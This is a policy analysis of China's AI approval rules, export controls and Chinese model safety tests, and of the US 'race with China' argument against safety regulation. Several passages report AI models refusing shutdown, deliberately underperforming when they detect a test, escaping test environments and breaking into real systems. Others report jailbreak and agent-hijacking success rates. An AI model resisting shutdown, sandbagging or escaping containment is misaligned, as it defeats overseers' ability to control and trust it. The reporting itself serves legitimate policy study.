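A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public only has to register with the local office of the internet regulator, the CAC, if its app sends users' questions to another company's approved model. If it has trained its own model, it must complete a full filing (*bei'an*) with the national regulator, which in practice means waiting for permission.

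Before launch, the start-up screens its training data for banned material. It also has to test the model with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, which Sheehan says range from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of the questions "correctly".

That pass mark suits a regulator who wants offending answers to be uncommon. It would be a poor standard for answers about weapons, since one useful answer to the wrong person could do great harm. A model that refused 90% of requests for help with a biological weapon would still help one time in ten, and anyone it refused could try again.

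The start-up applies through the CAC's local office, and regulators review its results. If they approve, the app must prominently display the model's name and filing number, or show them on its product page. The start-up must label what the chatbot produces. If the chatbot is meant as a companion, the start-up must also submit a safety assessment before launch and another when the chatbot reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

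Developers' duties continue after launch. Most companies have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the CAC's provincial office. Under separate guidance for generative AI, providers should report some serious incidents immediately, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users. Serious incidents under this guidance include large data leaks and grave violations of "core socialist values".

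### Approvals and penalties

By the end of October 2026 the CAC had approved 1,245 generative AI services, and its local offices had registered another 955 apps that use approved models. The pace has picked up during the year:

| Period in 2026 | New approvals | Total approved | New app registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July and August | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
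| September and October | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the earlier ones from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). These notices count only successful applications, so they don't show how many companies the CAC turned down or how long the approved ones waited. Only one of the 133 services approved in September and October offers human-like companionship.

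Most known enforcement concerns content, labels and missing paperwork. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI. It began with unapproved models, training data and labels, then turned to people who used AI to spread rumours, make pornography or impersonate others. In Shanghai, 15 large platforms joined a clean-up directed by the local regulator. By June 2025, platforms there had removed more than 820,000 items and taken about 2,700 AI agents offline. The Shanghai office also summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

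The CAC has also sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Both apps belong to ByteDance, so regulators seem to enforce the rules against even the largest developers.

The fines are small for companies of that size. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, regulators can fine a company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) and a responsible individual up to 1 million. Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* explains that the highest fines are for failures with especially severe consequences, and that regulators no longer have to start with a warning. Ten million yuan is less than 0.01% of what DeepSeek raised in 2026, so losing permission to operate would hurt a large developer far more.

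### What the rules cost companies

The testing requirements delayed the release of the first Chinese chatbots. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for permission after the rule took effect in 2023. Others moved from generative AI to industrial uses after seeing the requirements. He does not say how many companies did either, so the overall effect on the industry is hard to estimate.

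A developer that waits four months to launch a chatbot can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so it does not fall four months behind in capability. But until launch it earns no revenue from the chatbot and cannot learn from its users, which is worse for a start-up than for Alibaba or Tencent. Mint likewise notes that compliance costs can favour large, rich companies.

Regulators have since become easier to deal with. CAC officials had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. They learned by designing tests and reviewing the results, and Sheehan now calls enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". The CAC's figures are consistent with that, since 377 services passed in six months, although the number of applicants may also have grown. Sheehan says the 90% pass mark still applies, so regulators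 don't seem to have lowered the standard.

Experts disagree about how much these rules burden developers. Sheehan, who argues that regulation and competitiveness can coexist, calls China's AI rules the most extensive and burdensome in the world. In DigiChina's forum, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes a permissive stance towards generative AI. She links it to "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once it causes concrete problems.

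Both descriptions can be accurate, because the state checks what a chatbot says before the public can use it but has held off on broader laws about the technology. Waiting for problems to appear works reasonably well for addictive apps or fake videos, since regulators can respond after the first complaints. It is riskier for loss of control or a biological weapon, where the first serious incident could be a disaster.

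### Do the rules cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control?

| Risk | Binding rules | Guidance and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Banned political content | Tests, data screening and approval before launch | Technical standards with detailed requirements |
| Harm to users | Labelling and companion rules | Ethics guidelines |
| Help with weapons | General bans on illegal or dangerous content | AI Safety Governance Framework |
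| Cyberattacks | General cybersecurity duties and incident reports | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Loss of human control | Possibly ethics review of highly autonomous systems | Framework, agent guidelines and a draft mandatory standard |

A chatbot that explained how to make a bomb would break China's general bans on dangerous content, so developers have a reason to train models to refuse such requests. But none of the binding rules in force appears to require developers to test whether their models could help design a weapon, hack into a company or resist being shut down. Most Western proposals for frontier models focus on these tests.

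China's most detailed text on these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. The 2024 edition said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in that edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the usual concern with content. The framework has also covered the danger that AI makes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

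The latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), describes reported cases in which models refused to shut down, deliberately did worse after detecting a test, or broke out of test environments into real computer systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. It also points out that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models and that developers cannot repair every copy. This is a problem mainly for China's own companies.

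None of this is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework "is not mandatory" but that regulators may follow it. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes TC260's separate guidelines on AI ethics and safety, published in May 2026, as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

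Voluntary guidance in China can quickly become law. TC260 published a guide to labelling AI-generated content in August 2023, and two years later labels were compulsory. Guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may also become compulsory. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. They asked developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. The Straits Times calls this policy "guidelines", while The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a longer version of the same Reuters report, calls it "rules". Neither report mentions penalties.

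In July, China's standards authority approved work on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) describes it as the world's first. The standard is meant to address information leaks, tool misuse, and agents that exceed their permissions or stray from what the user wanted. Regulators could then use it to decide which products may go on sale. China Mobile, the state telecom company that invested in DeepSeek, is one of the three organisations leading the drafting. The standard covers only agents for the public, so it probably would not apply to an agent that a developer uses internally, for example to help build its next model.

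China's safeguards also differ from those in some Western proposals. Its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and anticipate that security researchers will test open models, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic advocates.

Chinese officials take the cyber risk seriously, but part of their concern is about American models. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's infrastructure. Fear of foreign models may lead the government to strengthen China's defences without tightening the rules for Chinese developers.

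### Export controls on Chinese models

A proposal from October 2026 could restrain China's leading developers more directly than any of the safety texts. The commerce ministry wants companies to get a licence before exporting the core technology of large AI models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need to meet only one of three conditions:

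- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some recognised measure, such as performance, safety or use.

No Chinese model had met the first condition by late October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the calculations it requires. But four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters, and the ranking condition could cover many others. The proposal exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to release their next models before the rule becomes final.

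Companies already have to register such exports with the ministry while the rule is in draft. It is unclear whether publishing a model's weights online counts as an export, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. If the final rule covers open releases, the state could stop a developer from publishing the weights of its best model.

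ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect Chinese intellectual property. Officials who decide on licences for that purpose would have little reason to ask whether a model is safe. The controls could still reduce misuse unintentionally, because a model that a company cannot publish is harder for criminals abroad to download.

### How do Chinese models do in safety tests?

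Western politicians and officials can most easily cite a result from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones in September 2025. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in this test, compared with 8% for the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

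CAISI also tested whether AI agents would follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in material they read while doing a job. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to do so as those running on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, they sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

Newer test results are more mixed. *Security Stress Test*, published in 2026 by the research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request the testers made directly, including requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But attackers with little skill bypassed its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A jailbreak already circulating for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes.

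A developer that prepared mainly for a fixed list of direct questions would get results like these. China's pre-launch test may therefore have contributed to the pattern, although direct requests are the easiest for any developer to block.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public methods for hijacking agents worked on it. When CAISI developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed US ones.

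CAISI gave the same model ten technical tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, without saying that the purpose was criminal, and the model never refused. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US ones. Z.ai published no safeguard or security results for CAISI to compare with these.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July. It completed the entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best US models did so in six or seven of ten. The US models ran without their usual safeguards, so the study does not show whether those safeguards would have prevented attacks better than Kimi K3's did.

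In August, Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment at the British institute. US models have done the same. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Is the comparison fair?

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on its own computers. It tested the closed US models through their developers' services. For GLM-5.2, CAISI says that it tested US models with their companies' extra filters switched on, and that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The tests therefore compare a Chinese model alone with a US model plus its filters.

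The test results are a poor guide to how well Chinese rules protect users in China, because a company there has to control the content of its whole service and can add its own filters. They are more useful for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy of the model, which runs without those filters. Even then, they understate the risk, because a skilled user can remove the model's built-in refusals altogether.

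Missing filters are unlikely to explain the whole gap. One of the four US models in the 2025 study, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. FAR.AI says anyone who can access DeepSeek V4 Pro through an online service could use the jailbreak that worked on it, which suggests that these services' filters do not block the jailbreak.

Weak safeguards were also common in US models not long before. In early 2025 the technology company Cisco tested several models using an automatic jailbreaking program and 50 harmful prompts. According to SecurityWeek, the program succeeded every time against DeepSeek's R1, 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1, and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models. US developers seem to have improved faster since then, and GLM-5.2's results show that Chinese developers can improve too.

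A model that answers more questions isn't necessarily more dangerous. CAISI's biology test measured whether answers were detailed but didn't check whether they were correct. Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the incident because the more restricted US models were less useful.

Politics affects how officials present the results. When CAISI released the DeepSeek study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Such rhetoric warrants more distrust than the results themselves, because CAISI publishes its methods and FAR.AI's findings are similar. Politics can also delay publication. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that indecisive leaders at the Commerce Department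 left the results unpublished for months.

### Does China restrain its own developers?

China does restrain its own AI developers, contrary to the race argument's second premise. Unlike US developers, they need permission to launch a public chatbot. But the premise is much closer to the truth for the risks at issue in the Western debate. China has described those risks in detail but has mostly left developers to decide what to do about them, and tests of their models have found serious weaknesses.

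The US federal government does not require tests for dangerous capabilities either. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up government testing 30 days before a powerful model's release, but companies can choose whether to take part. Both countries therefore rely largely on their developers' goodwill, and an American who objects to mandatory safety tests because China has none is objecting to a requirement that the US also lacks.

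Time that Chinese developers lose to censorship adds to *c* in the formula *L* − *w* + *c*, and so helps to preserve the US lead. But the approval process now seems to delay the leading developers only slightly, and probably less than the chip shortage does. China's existing rules therefore offset only short delays that Western governments impose on their own developers.

The mandatory standard for agents could change this. If the final text requires developers to prove that their agents stay within their permissions and stop when told to, China will have a binding rule on one of the risks that most worry Western researchers. If it requires only general precautions, developers could probably comply without changing much.

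## How are China's subsidies used to argue against Western safety rules?

US officials often cite China when they argue against safety rules or a slowdown, but they almost never mention its subsidies. They argue that the United States must not lose its lead, no matter how China got so close. Subsidies would add little to that case, because they lower the cost of developing AI in China without raising the cost of a safety test in California.

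### The argument and who makes it

A full version of the argument from subsidies would start with the Chinese state sharing the cost of chips, electricity and research, which lets Chinese developers survive losses that would ruin a private company elsewhere. Western developers have to earn, raise or borrow what they spend, and each test or waiting period uses up money and time. China and the United States are only months apart in AI, so a small handicap could decide which is ahead. Since developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of models, whoever gets ahead may stay there.

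Politicians make the argument much more briefly. Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump posted that "whoever wins AI, wins!" He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart (high IQ!) president", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

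House Speaker Mike Johnson has used the argument against both regulation and a moratorium. On 13 September, arguing against regulation, he warned that China would "overlap" the United States, as Murphy reported. Two days later he said that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). But he also said that companies could regulate themselves, and that if they wanted to slow down, "they should". That advice is inconsistent with his warning about China, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink the lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

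Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages talks with China on AI, makes the most dramatic version of the argument. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that the large US defence budget would then fail to protect the country. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was mainly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. The China argument is therefore also used outside the debate over safety rules.

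Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has argued against a US slowdown on the grounds that it would not stop "other adversaries" from advancing the technology. But in the same interview, described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he was open to outside audits and said the government should not simply rely on companies' own word that their models are safe.

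Some officials also object that rules would protect established companies, a concern unrelated to China. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that David Sacks joined Trump in defending minimal regulation on the weekend of Amodei's essay. Vice President JD Vance seemed to share Sacks's concern about established companies when he said that frontier companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

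### How often do subsidies come up?

In press reports of these remarks, none of the officials mentions subsidies. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* comes closest, paraphrasing Bessent as saying that the United States cannot slow down while China invests heavily in AI, but that investment could be private. His direct quotation is "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause".

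Bessent points to copying and chips to explain how Chinese developers keep up. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he told a House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", and that it was very important to keep advanced chips from other countries. This explanation fits the evidence better than one based on subsidies would.

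In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and asked for relief from the many AI bills before US state legislatures. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, state or private, although it may have benefited from cheap electricity and other indirect help. In June 2026, however, OpenAI asked for a binding national safety framework, with mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

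### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In a July 2025 speech launching his AI Action Plan, Trump called the competition with China "a fight that will define the 21st century", DIGIT reported. His foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) warned more vaguely that "global competitors" were racing to exploit the technology.

The recommendations reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) justify cutting regulation as a way to keep US companies in the lead. They mention China's fast-growing power grid, censorship in its models and its companies' influence on technical standards, but they do not present Chinese subsidies as a reason to cut rules.

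The plan had no federal safety law to repeal. Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The plan mainly called for agencies to look for other rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund its AI projects.

The plan also recommended some safety measures, so the White House did not treat competition with China as a reason to oppose every safety duty. It called for CAISI to test whether frontier models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and for research into how models work and how to control them. It also proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

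### The attempts to override state laws

U.S. states have regulated AI while Congress has not. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. Republicans in Congress tried that summer to block such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Another attempt failed in the autumn. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes criticism from both parties and some governors.

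On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He wrote on social media that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us". The order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), mentions only "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and names neither China nor subsidies. It objects that 50 different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force ideological bias into models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders.

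Only the first complaint has much to do with competition, and it supports uniform rules rather than weak ones, because a strict federal standard would get rid of the patchwork just as well as a lax one. The one state law that Trump singled out in the order, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, is not a safety rule for frontier developers.

The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said his state would continue to regulate AI. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many critics questioned the order's legal basis.

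Congress returned to the question in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop models. Trahan's office said the federal government would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since rewritten the safety part to leave stricter state laws in force, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. Congress has not overridden the states after more than a year of warnings about China.

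### Three proposals for frontier models

By early December 2026, three serious proposals to regulate frontier models were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
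|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main duty | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

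The race argument is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act than against the FRONTIER Act. An outside review under the FRONTIER Act might take place while a company trains its next model, so it need not slow progress. The SAFE AI Act would let the government pace development by limiting how fast a developer's models improve. It would also require tests before a company uses a new model internally, which would slow research if the company relies on its newest model to help build the next one. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and the gap with China could be quite different by then.

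All three proposals are still pending. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has "bristled" at anything that could hinder an industry he sees as critical to global competition and the stock market. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. If all Democrats voted to override, they would still need around 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

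Some Republicans may be willing to support safety rules. A new House caucus on AI safety, with chairs from both parties and more than two dozen members, aims to reduce the dangers without giving up the US lead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

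### What the White House has done itself

The Trump administration has restrained US developers more than its speeches about China suggest. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Critics warned that such unpredictable interventions could damage US leadership. Companies would at least know what to expect from a published rule with fixed tests.

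The June order on voluntary testing was stricter in draft. An early version would have made testing mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days of access to each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order asks for up to 30 days and rules out compulsory licences.

In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says they agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to have an internal team and outside auditors check their safety controls. They are due to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and set minimum internal standards a month later, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

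The accord makes it harder to argue that compulsory audits would let China take the lead. An audit takes the same staff and time whether or not the law requires it. Compulsory audits could still cost more if the regulator demanded pointless paperwork or if companies spent months in court. But a company that intends to keep its voluntary promises has little to lose from a law that requires the same things, and would gain some protection from rivals that break theirs.

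### Were Europe and Britain worried about China?

The European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act, but Chinese subsidies were not the stated reason. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the cost of regulation to make European companies more competitive. That effort was strongly influenced by a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, who found Europe falling behind both the United States and China.

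The delay mainly concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to postpone them. One of them requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The delay is therefore a poor example of a government giving up frontier safety rules because of China.

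Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but then delayed its bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration. Fear of China may have contributed indirectly, since it is one reason Washington is reluctant to regulate.

### Does a subsidy justify weaker rules?

Suppose state support saves a Chinese developer $500 million a year, and a safety rule costs its American rival $20 million. Dropping the rule would close 4% of the gap and give up all of the rule's benefits. A $500 million tax credit would close the whole gap and leave the rule in place. The size of the subsidy is therefore not evidence of whether the rule is worth keeping. If the subsidy justified dropping the rule, it would also justify dropping any other law that costs the company $20 million, including tax and fraud laws.

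Although Chinese subsidies narrow the gap, leading US developers still have far more funding than Chinese ones.

The subsidy argument is stronger for cheap open-weight models than for frontier ones. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that inspections, tests and a requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model would make it impossible to publish open-weight models in the United States. Users downloaded one Chinese model family, Alibaba's Qwen, three billion times in six months. A state that helps its companies give models away can win users from foreign companies that have to charge. But the obstacle Leavy describes is the withdrawal requirement, which lawmakers could drop for weaker open models and keep for the most dangerous ones, whether or not China subsidises its developers.

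Western safety rules can also apply to Chinese companies. A law that requires tests before a company offers a model to US customers can cover Alibaba as well as OpenAI. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may favour compulsory testing partly because it could keep cheap Chinese models out of the US market. The law would be difficult to enforce for models that people download, but businesses and cloud companies would have reason to obey it. In other countries, Chinese developers would still avoid the cost of US tests.

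### Other ways to respond

Governments can respond to subsidies with money, chips, power or trade measures, and Western governments have used all four. The US CHIPS and Science Act funds chip factories. In 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. The AI Action Plan proposed opening federal land to data centres and their power plants, and shortening environmental reviews. It also recommended giving academic researchers more access to compute.

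The Trump administration has reportedly discussed buying shares in OpenAI and other major AI developers before they go public, according to The Wire China. Such a purchase, like an investment by a Chinese state fund, would not necessarily be a subsidy. But a stake could make the government a less strict regulator, because any rule that reduced a company's profits would also reduce the value of the government's shares.

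The European Union plans to build "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in November 2026 that there would be seven, costing about €30 billion. That sum is around a quarter of what Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, so the gigafactories may help European developers but will not bring them level with China.

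Limits on chip sales target China's leading developers much more directly. In late 2026 members of both parties were trying to add new limits to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Johnson supports adding restrictions, so he has at least one way to protect the US lead without leaving American developers unregulated. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, increased support for the limits. Huang resigned in November but returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board.

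The administration's own record on chips is mixed. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If all of them were as fast as the H200, they would provide about as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make this year. Sales on that scale could narrow the US lead more than a requirement to hire auditors would.

### How much do safety rules cost?

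The best-known official estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from the European Commission, which published it when it proposed the law in 2021. For a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying it another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is 5% to 9% of the system's price. The estimate is for products such as hiring software and is of limited use for frontier models, which cost far more to build and which the original proposal did not specifically cover.

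The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, explains that these duties applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Most start-ups would have been exempt.

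Suppose a developer hires 50 people at $500,000 each to do this work and spends another $25 million on auditors and computing. The total of $50 million would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly the size of OpenAI or Anthropic. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, it would be about 10%, although a smaller developer would probably need fewer people. Rules like these could therefore help the largest companies against smaller American rivals, as Sacks and Vance fear, while making little difference to the race with China.

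The largest developers could also afford the fines in the draft. At the maximum of $1 million a day, a company that broke the law for a whole year would owe $365 million, which is less than 1% of $50 billion.

Delays can cost much more than paperwork. If a new model would raise that company's revenue by 10%, a 30-day delay would cost it about $410 million in sales, eight times the annual cost of compliance in the example. The company could continue its research in the meantime, though, as companies can during China's approval process. Opponents of safety rules have a stronger case when they object to long waiting periods or limits on internal use than when they object to reports and audits.

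### Would a Chinese lead be dangerous?

The last premise of the race argument is that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks that safety rules reduce. The main fear is military. Amodei, who agrees with Bessent about the danger, wrote that Chinese projects would be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. AI can also find flaws in the software that runs power stations or weapons, and a country that found them first could attack before its enemy repaired them.

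Another fear is that an authoritarian government would use AI to watch and control people more closely. More capable AI could read messages and track people's movements with far fewer human censors and police. But China could do this at home without leading the world in AI, since its systems would only need to be good enough for the job. A lead would matter more for selling or imposing such systems elsewhere.

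A leading country might also coerce others by threatening to cut off technology they depend on. China has already used its rare earth exports this way. Victor Gao, of a Chinese think tank, has said China's control of these minerals would "deny the United States any chance of achieving AI for evil purposes". Open-weight models give China less leverage than minerals do, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing withholds future versions.

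In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he objects that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. China could have more AI in its factories while the United States had better military software. A drone needs a good model, but also minerals, factories, engineers and trained soldiers. Bauschard argues that a lead is dangerous when it lets one country do something specific that the other cannot stop, such as disable the other's weapons.

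His sharper objection is that a country may not be able to control an AI powerful enough to give it a decisive lead. If AI remains an ordinary tool, industry, energy and alliances will still matter, and a few months' lead is unlikely to decide a war. If AI becomes powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, there is little reason to assume that the country that built it will still control it, and without that control the lead would not protect Americans or Chinese.

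In a dangerous case between these two, AI could become good enough at hacking or directing drones to give one side a serious advantage while still mostly following orders. That seems plausible, given how well US models already find and exploit software flaws. But models have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised, so developers' control is already incomplete. A government that relied on such AI in a crisis would need the tests and monitoring that safety rules require, if only to be sure it could control its own weapons.

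A larger US lead may make Americans safer from Chinese AI but also make a conventional war more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might attack Taiwan or US interests if it believed American companies were about to build human-level AI. Chinese officials describe their fears much as Bessent does. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

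A simple inequality shows what someone has to believe to reject a safety rule because of China. Let *r* be the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, and *H* the harm that the catastrophe would do. Let *q* be the amount by which the rule raises the probability of a Chinese lead, and *D* the harm from that lead. Leaving aside the rule's other costs and benefits, it is worth adopting if

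*rH* > *qD*

If a rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the probability of a Chinese lead by two, it is worth adopting only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the lead. Bessent, who says that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, would presumably reject the rule. Someone who expects a catastrophe to kill most people would accept it. Both could support a rule that does not raise the probability of a Chinese lead, as may be true of many reporting rules.

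The harms *H* and *D* also overlap. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would take the same risks that US companies are trying to prevent, so a Chinese lead could make a catastrophe more likely. That raises *D*, but it is an argument against Western safety rules only if Chinese developers would be less careful than the Western developers those rules leave unregulated.

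## How are the same facts used to argue for safety rules or slower development?

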